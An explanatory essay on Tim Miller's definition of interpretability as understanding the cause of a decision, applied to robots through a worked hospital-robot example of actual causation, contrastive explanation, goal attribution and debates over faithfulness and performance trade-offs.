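# Interpretability as understanding the cause of a decision, and its application to robots

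## What does this definition of interpretability say, and where does it come from?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Researchers use the word mostly for machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The people who build these systems often cannot tell why they produced a particular output. The same problem arises with the physical actions of robots. When a delivery robot halts in an empty corridor, it has made a decision in the field's broad sense of the word, and the people nearby may not know why.

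The usual wording of this definition comes from the computer scientist Tim Miller, whose working definition of interpretability was "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller (2018) used it in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. Miller argued there that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

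### The words of the definition

"Degree" means that one system can be more interpretable than another. The definition doesn't include a unit of measurement, so anyone who wants to compare how interpretable two robots are has to choose a test and justify it.

The word "observer" makes interpretability depend on who is observing. When a car brakes, a maintenance engineer reading its logs may fully understand why, while a pedestrian watching from the kerb may have no idea. It therefore makes little sense to call a robot interpretable without saying for whom. The observer can also be someone who was not present, such as an investigator who reviews the recordings a month after a crash.

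"Understand" is the least precise of the five words. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature on interpretability, Beisbart and Räz (2022) report that some philosophers count abilities as part of understanding, such as foreseeing what a theory implies without working through the whole derivation. On that view, a passenger who can only repeat an explanation does not yet understand it.

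Miller's definition differs from most competing definitions because it refers to the cause of a decision. Philosophers disagree about what a cause is, but most of the accounts Miller reviews are based on what would have happened if events had been different.

Miller uses "decision" to cover any output of an AI system, including categorisations and choices of action. A robot's decisions therefore include taking a route, grasping an object, swerving and staying still, and the word does not imply that the robot deliberated. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish global interpretability, which is knowing the general patterns in a system's behaviour, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for one specific decision. Miller's definition leans towards the local kind because it refers to "a decision" in the singular,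 and Miller's paper does too because it concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events.

### Where the wording comes from

Miller credits the definition to Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, a survey written for a workshop on explainable AI. According to Beisbart and Räz, Biran and Cotton call a system interpretable if people can understand its "operations", either through introspection or through an explanation that the system produces. Their definition differs from Miller's version in that it doesn't use the words "degree", "cause" or "decision".

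An earlier version of Miller's paper also suggests that the wording is Miller's own. It contains the same wording as the later version, but introduces it as "a simple definition" and credits nobody. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes Miller as having adapted Biran and Cotton's definition. That seems fair, since the idea owes something to them even though the words are Miller's. Miller and colleagues also wrote for the same workshop as Biran and Cotton. Their paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), used a short literature survey to test whether the social sciences were having enough influence on the field.

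Biran and Cotton's definition requires a person to understand the operations of a system, while Miller's rewording requires them to understand the cause of a decision. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) interprets Biran and Cotton as restricting the term to internal operations. An engineer can know how every module of a self-driving car operates and still not know why the car braked on a particular occasion. A passenger who saw a dog run out may know the reason without knowing anything about the modules.

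Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), now in its third edition, has long been a common introduction to the subject. In an online version of its chapter *Interpretability*, Molnar credits Miller with the definition but writes "human" where Miller wrote "observer". The change rules out a machine as the observer, but this matters little because Miller writes throughout about explaining decisions to people and is unlikely to have had machines in mind.

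### Interpretability, explanation and justification

Miller attached some choices about neighbouring words to the definition, and not everyone has accepted them.

Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, argues that they are distinct requirements for machine-learning systems. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines explainability as explanation for ordinary people, and interpretability in the narrower sense as explanation for theorists. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines explainability as the degree to which a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, and interpretability as the degree to which someone gains and can use that information. Beisbart and Räz side with Miller. They find no systematic distinction that either computer scientists or philosophers agree on, and think it more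 natural to equate the two terms and explain both in terms of understanding. Much of this disagreement is about labels. There is a real difference between what a system offers and what a person takes away from it, but Miller can account for it too, because Miller gives "explanation" a separate meaning.

For Miller, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and giving one is only one way to bring about understanding. A designer can also make the decisions themselves easier to understand. If a robot arm swings early and plainly towards the left-hand cup, observers can tell which cup it is going for without being told. Miller also allows for introspection, a term from Biran and Cotton's definition that seems to mean looking into the system directly. A robot can therefore be highly interpretable without ever explaining anything, and frequent explanations don't guarantee that observers will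 understand its decisions.

Miller also follows Biran and Cotton in separating explanation from justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but need not describe how the system reached it. If a car slows down outside a school, the risk of children running into the road justifies the decision, but the cause may have been a speed limit stored in the map or a shadow that the camera software classified as a person. A passenger who hears only the justification may approve of the decision and still be surprised when the car brakes for a shadow on an empty motorway.

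Justifications can be useful. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) present a method for producing them, reasoning that a prediction is of limited use to a decision-maker who cannot justify trusting it. Beisbart and Räz suggest that the right to an explanation in European data-protection law arguably aims at justification, since people affected by an algorithm's decision want to know what reasons support it. Miller grants that when an explanation is meant to win someone's trust, persuading them that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. By Miller's definition, though, such persuasion does not add to interpretability.

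### Rival definitions

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Molnar's textbook changes this to "consistently predict", and that version circulates widely. The definition is attractive because a researcher can score a user's predictions but can't directly observe whether the user understands a cause. But a person can have either predictive ability or causal understanding without the other. A warehouse worker may learn that a robot always stops at one doorway, and predict every stop, without finding out that a reflective strip on the door frame is interfering with its laser scanner. An investigator can also establish exactly what caused one crash and still be unable to predict the next.

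Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, have put the predictive idea into mathematics. Let *m* be the function that the system computes, *h* the reasoning of a particular user, and τ a translation from the system's variables into terms that the user understands. The system is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)).

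On the left-hand side, the system computes an output and someone translates it into human terms. On the right-hand side, someone translates the input first, and the user works out the answer alone. In the paper's example, the system decides whether an object is even from two numerical features, which translate as "one" and "red". If a user knows that an object is not a one and concludes that it is even, as the system does, the two sides agree for that input. If they agree for only some inputs, the system is partly interpretable, so the formal version keeps Miller's "degree" and the dependence on a particular person. Checking every input is infeasible, since an image of just 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than 10³⁰. The authors therefore look for a small set of concepts that carries all the relevant information.

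Barbiero and colleagues argue that their definition also covers Miller's. They regard the system's concepts and parameters as the causes of its output, and a user can include these in the comparison. This argument seems insufficient, because the equation compares results, and two processes can reach identical results for different reasons.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or to present it in understandable terms, to a human. This definition emphasizes presentation and does not mention cause. They acknowledge that someone can offer a feasible explanation that does not correspond to any causal structure, and they consider this mismatch useful because it exposes a potential problem.

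Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, denies that "interpretability" has a single meaning. Lipton found that researchers in the literature wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting purposes, and that their methods fell into two broad groups. Some methods make a model's workings visible, which Lipton calls transparency. Others provide explanations after the fact, such as a sentence or a highlighted image, that may not show how the model works. This account of how researchers use the word is hard to dispute, and Miller's definition is compatible with it because it uses one of the existing meanings. That meaning suits robots, since people usually want to know why a robot did a particular thing.

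### From readable rules to black boxes

People were putting such questions to computers long before machine learning became dominant. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, traces the practice to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with rules gathered from human specialists. When a user typed HOW after a conclusion, the medical system MYCIN listed the rules that had led to it. When a user typed WHY in response to one of the program's questions, MYCIN displayed its current goal. But long chains of rules were hard to follow, developers found the traces of little help with the harder bugs, and HOW and WHY did not cover some parts of the program, including the code that drew up lists of drugs. A successor, NEOMYCIN, therefore expressed its reasoning strategy as explicit rules too, so that explanations could refer to it. By the early 1990s, the Explainable Expert Systems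 project was generating answers in ordinary language from a record of the program's design.

All of this depended on rules that a person could read, and a neural network has none. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Engineers call such a network a black box, which is slightly misleading, because they can inspect every number in it. But according to Beisbart and Räz, so many units interact in such complex ways that scientists cannot easily match their activity to features that people recognise in the data. Preece adds that a set of weights is unlikely to be informative to developers or users.

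### The parts of a robot

Most robots process information in a chain. First, cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors deliver raw measurements, and software turns them into an estimate of what is where. The planner uses this estimate to choose a route, a trajectory or a sequence of actions. The controller converts the plan into commands for motors or brakes, many times a second, and corrects for slipping wheels or a heavy load. There is usually also a simpler safety backup outside the chain that can stop the robot whatever the planner has chosen, for instance when someone steps inside a marked zone around an industrial arm.

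Any of these could have stopped the delivery robot described at the beginning, and the halt would look much the same from outside. The sensing software may have misclassified a reflection as a person, or the planner may have calculated that the corridor was too narrow. The controller may have failed to get traction on a wet floor, or dust on a scanner may have triggered the safety backup.

A robot's *policy* is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. A policy can be a single, easily read line, such as "stop if anything is closer than half a metre", or a trained neural network with billions of weights. Such a network may replace only the planner or nearly the whole chain from sensing to movement. A vision-language-action model, for example, turns camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the cup in the sink") directly into movements. The interesting decisions then happen inside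 a black box, and there may be no separate plan for an engineer to inspect.

### Who the observers are

Preece notes that the builders of expert systems already had to satisfy both developers, who wanted to find faults, and users, who wanted to know whether they could rely on a conclusion. Robots have a wider audience because they move among people who never chose to use them.

An *operator* supervises one or more robots and decides which tasks to give them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, planned its explainable AI programme with this person in mind. In slides by its programme manager, Gunning, an operator directs autonomous systems through a series of missions, receives an explanation of their behaviour in a review afterwards, and decides which tasks to delegate in future. A *passenger* in a self-driving car has less to decide, and mostly wants to know whether a sudden manoeuvre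 was a response to something real. A *bystander*, such as a pedestrian about to cross in front of that car, needs to know what it will do in the next two seconds, and can be given only a brief signal, such as a flashing light.

An *engineer* has hours to investigate, with access to the logs and the code, and cares less about one odd manoeuvre than about the fault that would cause it again. Engineers' questions also vary in how specific they are. For self-driving cars, Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a range from general curiosity about how the cars make decisions, to checks of a broad property such as safe driving in towns, to a specific list of scenarios, such as the sensor inputs that would take a car 10 centimetres off the road.

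An *investigator* must establish what caused an accident well enough for a court or a regulator. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a British programme on the safety of autonomous systems, contrasts this task with that of a project for which no accident is acceptable. The investigator needs a reliable account of one past event, while the project may put more weight on predicting what the system will do next. A robot that serves one of these needs well may do little for the other.

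## What is the cause of a robot's decision, and what does understanding it take?

An investigator who asks what caused a crash and a nurse who asks why a delivery robot is late both want to know the cause of one particular event. Philosophers call this actual causation, and distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of an accident that happened because of a car's faulty brakes, not because of the rain or the driver's drunkenness. Miller's definition of interpretability concerns actual causation, because it refers to the cause of a single decision.

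Most accounts of actual causation start from a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. On the simplest account, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. David Hume stated a version of this in 1748, David Lewis gave it a formal basis in 1973, and lawyers know it as the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in its 2024 revision, notes that some forty years of intense discussion have cast doubt on any such simple analysis. The idea still works well in easy cases, and a small invented example shows how it works and where it fails.

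### A robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a hospital robot is taking linen to a ward. Its planner scores each route and picks the one with the lowest score. The short corridor scores 40 and the long one scores 70, but if a "blocked" flag is on, the planner adds 100 to the short corridor's score. One morning the software misclassifies dirt on the laser scanner as an obstacle and turns the flag on. The robot takes the long corridor, although the short one is empty.

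Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe such situations with variables and equations, where each equation shows how one variable depends on others. Let *D* be 1 if there is dirt on the scanner and *B* be 1 if the flag is on:

*B* = *D*

cost of the short corridor = 40 + 100 × *B*

route = long if the cost of the short corridor is above 70, otherwise short.

The equations only run one way. Dirt turns the flag on, but turning the flag off by hand does not clean the scanner.

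In informal terms, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both really happened.
2. If the event had been different, the outcome would not have occurred. (Some versions of the definition apply this test under special circumstances, which matter later.)
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

To apply the second condition, one changes a single thing at a time and works out the route again.

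| Change | Short corridor | Long corridor | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 70 | long |
| No dirt on the scanner | 40 | 70 | short |
| Dirt, but the flag stays off | 40 | 70 | short |
| The penalty is 20, not 100 | 60 | 70 | short |
| The long corridor costs 150 | 140 | 150 | short |
| The short corridor normally costs 10 | 110 | 70 | long |
| The robot is carrying meals, not linen | 140 | 70 | long |

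The dirt, the flag, the size of the penalty and the cost of the long corridor are all causes of the detour. The normal cost of the short corridor is not a cause, because even if it were zero, the penalty would raise it to 100. The linen isn't a cause either, since it appears in no equation. A trolley in the short corridor could have produced the same detour, but there was no trolley, and a cause must be something that really happened. "Dirt and linen" together would pass the test of change, but a cause can't have superfluous parts, so the linen is excluded. Halpern and Pearl make the same point about a fire supposedly caused by lighting a match and sneezing.

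Even this very simple robot's decision has four causes, so "the cause" in Miller's definition can't mean a single cause. The list of causes also depends on who draws up the model. If the modeller treats the penalty as fixed background, it can't be a cause, just as oxygen can't be a cause of a fire if the modeller takes it for granted. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength, because people then have to argue about which model better represents the part of the world they care about. An engineer who is thinking of changing the penalty has good reason to include it, though a nurse probably doesn't.

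### When the but-for test fails

Now suppose that someone leaves a trolley in the short corridor while the scanner is still dirty. The dirt or the trolley alone is enough to turn the flag on, so with *T* for the trolley the first equation becomes *B* = max(*D*, *T*). Removing just one of them would leave the flag on, so by the but-for test neither caused the detour. That can't be right, because with a clean scanner and an empty corridor there would have been no detour. Only the flag and the prices still pass the test.

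Halpern and Pearl respond by applying the test under a contingency, meaning a supposed change to something else. If the trolley had not been there, the detour would have depended on the dirt, so the dirt is a cause, and the trolley is a cause by the same reasoning. They restrict which contingencies count so that the supposed change does not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

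This version still counts too many things as causes. Suppose the long corridor had cost 120. The robot would then have taken the short corridor if that corridor's normal cost had been 10, for a total of 110, but not at its real normal cost of 40. The definition therefore makes the normal cost a cause of the detour, although it made no difference at the real costs. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The earlier definition makes the antidote a cause of the drinker's survival.

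Halpern's modified definition allows other variables to be held at the values they really had, but not to take new ones. For a cause *X* = *x* and an outcome φ, there must be an alternative value *x*′ and a set of other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, such that

[*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.

In words, if *X* had been *x*′ while the variables in *W* kept their real values, the outcome would not have occurred. The normal cost of the short corridor no longer counts as part of the cause. Changing only the dirt or only the trolley never turns the flag off, so under this definition the two together are the cause, and each is part of it. That seems a reasonable description, and it is useful to the staff because if a porter moves the trolley, the robot will still take the long way round until someone cleans the scanner.

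The result changes again if the software checks the scanner first and looks at the camera, which would show the trolley, only if the scanner reports a clear corridor. The scanner reported an obstacle, so the software never looked at the camera. If we remove the dirt while holding "the camera turned on the flag" at its real value of "no", the flag is off, so the dirt is a cause. The trolley is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing, whatever else we hold fixed. The structure matches Halpern's example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

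Someone watching from the corridor can't tell the two versions of the robot apart, so an investigator who wants to know whether the trolley contributed has to find out in what order the software reads its sensors. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved that the modified definition is the right one, and sees no convincing way to prove this for any definition; at most, one can show that a definition is useful.

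### Why this and not that?

Miller draws two findings from the social sciences about the explanations people ask for. The first is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The outcome the observer had in mind instead of the real one is called the *foil*. The second is that explanations are selected, meaning that people usually expect one or two causes out of what may be a very long list.

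The same detour needs different explanations for different foils. If the nurse asks why the robot took the long corridor rather than the short one, the answer is that dirt on the scanner turned on the flag. But suppose the robot could also have waited for the flag to clear, and its planner assigned the wait an expected cost of 60. Waiting and then using the short corridor would have cost 100, compared with 70 for the long corridor. If the nurse asks why the robot took the long corridor rather than waiting, the answer is the expected length of the wait. The dirt doesn't explain this choice, because the scanner would have been dirty whether the robot waited or not.

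*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Lipton's three-year-old son threw food on the floor and explained that he was full. This might explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate.

A good answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) builds this requirement into Halpern and Pearl's framework, for both "rather than" questions and "but" questions, such as why one robot took the long corridor but another took the short one. The paper criticises AI researchers who give two complete explanations, one for each outcome, and leave the person to find the difference.

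Contrast can make explanation easier, because one can often give the relevant difference without knowing every cause. But people often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Someone who asks "Why did the robot go that way?" may be wondering why it didn't take the short corridor, wait, or follow yesterday's route. Miller suggests that a system could ask which alternative the person means, or guess from what is abnormal in the situation or from the person's gaze and gestures. Taking the foil to be "not going that way" doesn't help, because a full answer would then have to include all the causes.

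Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think why-questions about plain facts have no foil. In their view, answering these questions requires an unbroken causal chain, and people usually ask them out of curiosity. An accident investigator's question seems closer to this kind than to the nurse's, because the investigator may not know in advance which alternative will matter.

Selection helps to explain why most people would mention the dirt, which is unusual, and not the penalty for the long corridor, which is the same every day, although both are causes. Selection also makes explanations easy to get wrong, since a true cause can still be the wrong one to mention. Miller therefore does not count printing out a robot's whole causal chain as explaining its decision. Even if the chain is correct, most people couldn't use it.

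### Understanding part of a robot

Because a robot has several parts, a person can also understand one part and miss the cause of a decision in another. Suppose a hospital technician knows the planner perfectly and sees in the log that the short corridor had a cost of 140. The planner correctly chose the lower-cost route. The technician concludes that something is in the corridor and sends a porter to move it. The technician is right about the planner, but the cause that mattered was in the sensing.

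In other cases the cause is the controller or a safety backup, as when an emergency system brakes a self-driving car. Someone who attributes every movement to the planner will be wrong in these cases, and may be more confident than someone who knows nothing about planners.

In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) review work on causal explanation in robots and find that much of it covers the robot's plan, though some explanations have to concern a failure or a perceptual anomaly, where the robot perceived something unexpected. They place the question "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the highest rung of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causation, which is imagining what would have happened otherwise. The lowest rung is noticing regularities, and the middle one is predicting the effects of an action. A robot that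 records only its plan can list its steps but can't work out what it would have done with a clean scanner.

Causes can also be described at different levels. Miller applies Aristotle's four kinds of cause to a planner for search-and-rescue robots. One can explain the robot's behaviour by its hardware, the description of the world given to the planner, the planning algorithm, or the mission's goal. Miller expects questions about goals to be common when a robot has several.

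### Causes and reasons

People normally explain one another's actions by goals. If someone asks why a porter took the long corridor, people answer with what the porter was trying to do, not with what the porter's nerve cells were doing. The psychologist Bertram Malle has developed probably the most detailed account of how such explanations work, and Miller relies on it heavily.

In Malle's account, people explaining behaviour first decide whether it was intentional. If a porter trips, people look for causes, such as a wet floor. If a porter chooses a route, people can explain the choice in three ways. They can give the porter's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires she acted on ("She thought the short corridor was blocked"). They can describe the background to those reasons, such as her personality or habits ("She's a cautious person"). Or they can say what allowed the action to succeed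 ("She had a key to the side door").

A reason in this sense must be the person's own. The belief that the corridor was blocked can be the porter's reason even if it was false. A reason also differs from a justification, which may be a good argument that the porter never considered.

People also talk this way about machines and even shapes. In a 1944 experiment that Miller describes, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. According to Miller, De Graaf and Malle argue that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect the same kind of explanations they use for human behaviour.

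An experiment on driving tested part of this. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, made short animated films of 14 traffic scenarios seen from above. In one of them, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child then runs out from behind a truck. The researchers recruited 54 people in the United States, showed each of them seven films and asked for four things in writing. One was a plain description. The others were explanations, and the instructions pushed each towards a different type:

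- A *teleological* explanation refers to purposes. The participants had to explain why the car took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- A *mechanistic* explanation refers to what influenced the car.
- A *counterfactual* explanation says what change to the scene would have made the car act differently.

Half of the writers read that the blue vehicle was a "self-driving car", and half that it was a "car". A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations, not including the plain descriptions. Each rater saw one scenario and 13 explanations of it, and scored each explanation on qualities such as how satisfying and complete it was, and how much it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions.

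The raters preferred the teleological and mechanistic explanations to the counterfactual ones, but the differences were small (estimates of 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model). How much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals had a larger effect, and best predicted both its perceived quality and whether raters felt it helped them judge when to trust the car. This held even when the researchers had not asked for an explanation about goals. People also mentioned purposes without being asked to, using phrases such as "to let" or "in order to" in 138 of 361 plain descriptions. That count may be too high, because "wait to" was by far the most common of these phrases, and people can say that a car waited to turn without thinking much about its intentions.

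Calling the vehicle self-driving made no detectable difference to how goal-directed or how good the explanations seemed. This is fairly strong evidence that people write about a vehicle in the same way whether or not it is described to them as self-driving. It is weaker evidence about how people receive explanations, because only the writers' instructions varied, while the questions to the raters always called the vehicle a self-driving car.

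The result is compatible with Miller's claim that people want contrasts, because the teleological instruction was contrastive. It called for an explanation of why the car acted as it did "over different actions", while the counterfactual instruction called for a change to the scene. Earlier work had favoured counterfactuals in simpler settings. In an experiment by Celar and Byrne that Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, people judged an app that decided whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. They were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement of what had put the person over it.

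The study's main limitation for interpretability is that it measured what people liked. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether goal-based explanations help anyone predict what a car will do. The people who wrote the explanations had only the films and the blue car's stated destination to go on, not a real car's software. Their explanations show how people think about such behaviour, but not whether that thinking would be right about a particular vehicle.

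### Can an explanation by goals be true of a machine?

A goal can be a cause of a machine's decision, at least for some machines. A hospital robot's planner, for example, stores a destination. If that destination had been the kitchen instead of the ward, the robot would have gone somewhere else, so the destination is an actual cause of the journey in Halpern and Pearl's sense. This doesn't require the robot to want anything. Similarly, if a car stops because its planner has calculated that driving on would hit a pedestrian, "It stopped to avoid the pedestrian" is a loose but accurate description of that calculation.

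Knowing a robot's goal also helps people predict what it will do. Heider argued that intentional action differs from physical causation in that someone who fails one way will try another. A wall would stop iron filings from reaching a magnet, but Romeo would climb it or knock it down to reach Juliet. The hospital robot is closer to Romeo, since it takes another route when a corridor is blocked.

But an explanation by goals can be true without answering the question. "It wanted to reach the ward" explains why the robot was moving, but not why it took the long corridor rather than the short one, because both lead to the ward. "It believed the short corridor was blocked" uses Malle's other ingredient, belief, and explains the choice better. This is accurate as long as "believed" means only that the flag was on, but it leaves out the dirt that someone has to clean.

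In other cases the goal belongs to somebody else. Miller cites Daniel Dennett's example of ball bearings, which are round because their designers needed them to be round. An emergency brake is likewise meant to protect pedestrians, though it may contain only a rule about distance. A trained network that turns camera images directly into movements may have no stored destination to change, and a goal may be only a convenient summary of its behaviour. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could draw attention away from a car's designers by describing the car as if it were a person who had decided badly.

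### Is the concept clear, and does anyone need it?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the concept of interpretability is clear or needed. Her doubt about clarity can be partly answered for the hospital robot, because anyone can list the variables, change them one at a time, and check whether a nurse's account of the detour agrees with the result. A network with billions of weights has no obvious list of variables, so two engineers could describe it differently and arrive at different causes, and Miller's definition doesn't determine which of them is right. The word "understand" remains vague for both kinds of robot.

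Krishnan argues that we don't need interpretability because people want it for the sake of other goals, which they can usually achieve in other ways. Buijsman goes through the main examples. A system's reliability may be enough to justify relying on it. To find discrimination, one can examine the system's outputs and training data. When a system and a person disagree, one can test which features of the case each is responding to. Buijsman also discusses a similar argument by London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works.

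Buijsman replies that a doctor who prescribes aspirin can still say why, for instance because it has helped similar patients. A system's general reliability also doesn't show whether a particular output is sound. Software can flag a case as unusual, but it can't show whether the system handled the case sensibly. When people disagree, they normally settle it by asking each other for reasons, not just for a list of the facts each considered. Buijsman concedes that none of this proves that explanations are required, and suspects that it is partly an empirical question whether people catch more mistakes when they know why a system produced an output.

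The hospital robot example suggests that the two positions suit different purposes. If the robot reaches the ward on time nearly every day, the hospital can sensibly keep using it without anyone understanding its routes. But the technician can't tell from a record of punctual deliveries whether to clean the scanner or move a trolley. Krishnan could answer that the technician need only clean the scanner and see what happens, but that would work by finding the cause. Krishnan also allows that interpretability may be needed for scientific discovery, where the aim is a causal explanation, and for public acceptance.

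Miller defines interpretability as a matter of degree, so it does not require understanding every cause of a decision. This answers another objection, that nobody could ever meet the definition. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a fully interpretable model as one for which a person can understand the full set of causes of an output, which is out of reach for a large network. But Mittelstadt adds that explaining a single output does not strictly require knowing everything that went on inside the model. Similarly, Miller remarks that most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang.

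James Woodward's account of explanation, which Buijsman summarises, offers a way to think about these degrees. In this account, an explanation gives a generalisation that shows how the outcome would change if the cause were different, and a better explanation answers more questions about what would happen under different conditions. A nurse who knows only that dirt caused the detour can say what would happen if the scanner were clean. An engineer who knows the travel times and the penalty can also say what would happen if the long corridor became slower or the penalty smaller.

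This also allows for simplified models. Researchers often build a simpler model that imitates a black box, and Mittelstadt treats it as a tool from which people can derive explanations. A model that imitates only part of the system's behaviour may be accurate only for that part, so making it simpler can mean covering fewer situations. "The robot takes the short corridor unless it thinks it's blocked" is a simplified model, and it is always correct at the present costs. If building work raised the cost of the long corridor to 150, the robot would head for the short corridor with its flag still on, since 140 is less than 150. A nurse who relied on the simple rule would not expect this and could be standing in the way.

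## How does interpretability differ from accuracy, transparency and trust?

When people discuss a robot's decisions, "accuracy" can mean task performance or faithfulness. Task performance is how well the robot does its job, such as whether it delivers linen on time without hitting anyone. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced a decision. A robot can score well on either while the people around it still have no idea why it acts as it does.

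*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot that performs well but is hard to interpret. A tired person is walking home at night, and the robot follows quietly at a constant, safe distance until there is room to overtake. The robot is navigating well, but the person can't tell why it is following them and becomes frightened. US self-defence law requires only a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent, so the person might be justified in hitting the robot. In the opposite case, a robot whose only rule is "stop if anything is closer than half a metre" would hardly move in a crowded hospital lobby, but anyone who knew the rule could say why it had stopped.

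Faithfulness and interpretability can also occur without each other. Suppose the nurse asks the hospital robot why it took the long corridor, and its screen shows every line of the cost calculation. All of it is true, but the nurse still doesn't understand the decision. Suppose instead that the robot plays a recorded message, "Avoiding a busy corridor", which is false. A porter beside it notices the dirt on the scanner and knows from experience how dirt affects the robot, so the porter understands the detour despite the message. The message couldn't have produced that understanding, but it could have made the porter feel that there was nothing more to find out.

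An explanation can even match a robot's behaviour almost perfectly and still be unfaithful. If a cleaner wipes the scanner every day at noon, "it takes the long corridor in the mornings" may be right for nearly every trip, even though the robot's calculation doesn't use the time of day. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses a real dispute of this kind about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Its scores could still correlate with race, because age and criminal history do in the data. A model that uses race can therefore imitate the scores without showing how COMPAS computes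 them.

Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the original model and make it unnecessary. This follows from Rudin's definition of an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. The argument is less convincing for an answer to a single why-question. "The blocked flag was on" leaves out nearly everything about the hospital robot, but it is still a true answer to why the robot took that detour.

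### Does interpretability cost performance?

Rudin calls it a myth that a system must give up some performance to become interpretable, though many researchers believe it. DARPA's call for proposals for its explainable AI programme illustrated the trade-off with a chart on which better-performing methods were harder to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes have no units.

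Rudin's argument concerns data made up of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. With such data, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A program called CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

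CORELS works by searching a family of readable models for the model *f* with the lowest value of

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (size of *f*),

where the size is the number of rules and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. So the formula does trade accuracy against simplicity. It is also true that restricting a search to readable models can't improve the best possible fit to a fixed set of data. Rudin's claim is that the loss is often negligible and that real projects don't keep their data fixed. When Rudin and others worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

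This argument is harder to apply to a robot that acts from raw camera images. Even a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and none of them means anything by itself. The rule "Brake if pixel 40,112 is dark" is readable but uninformative, and a list of such rules long enough to recognise a pedestrian would be as obscure as a neural network. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) show that the same problem arises when the input is only two numbers. A decision tree, which is a branching set of if-then questions, can learn to separate the points on either side of the diagonal line *y* = *x*, but it has to approximate the line with many small rules. Sheh and Monteath consider these rules as uninformative to a person as a network's weights.

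In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton adds that simple models often perform as well as neural networks only after engineers have converted the raw data into elaborate features, which may be hard to understand. The choice is then between a simple model with obscure inputs and a network that is hard to understand but uses inputs anyone can look at, such as camera images. Lipton also warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks.

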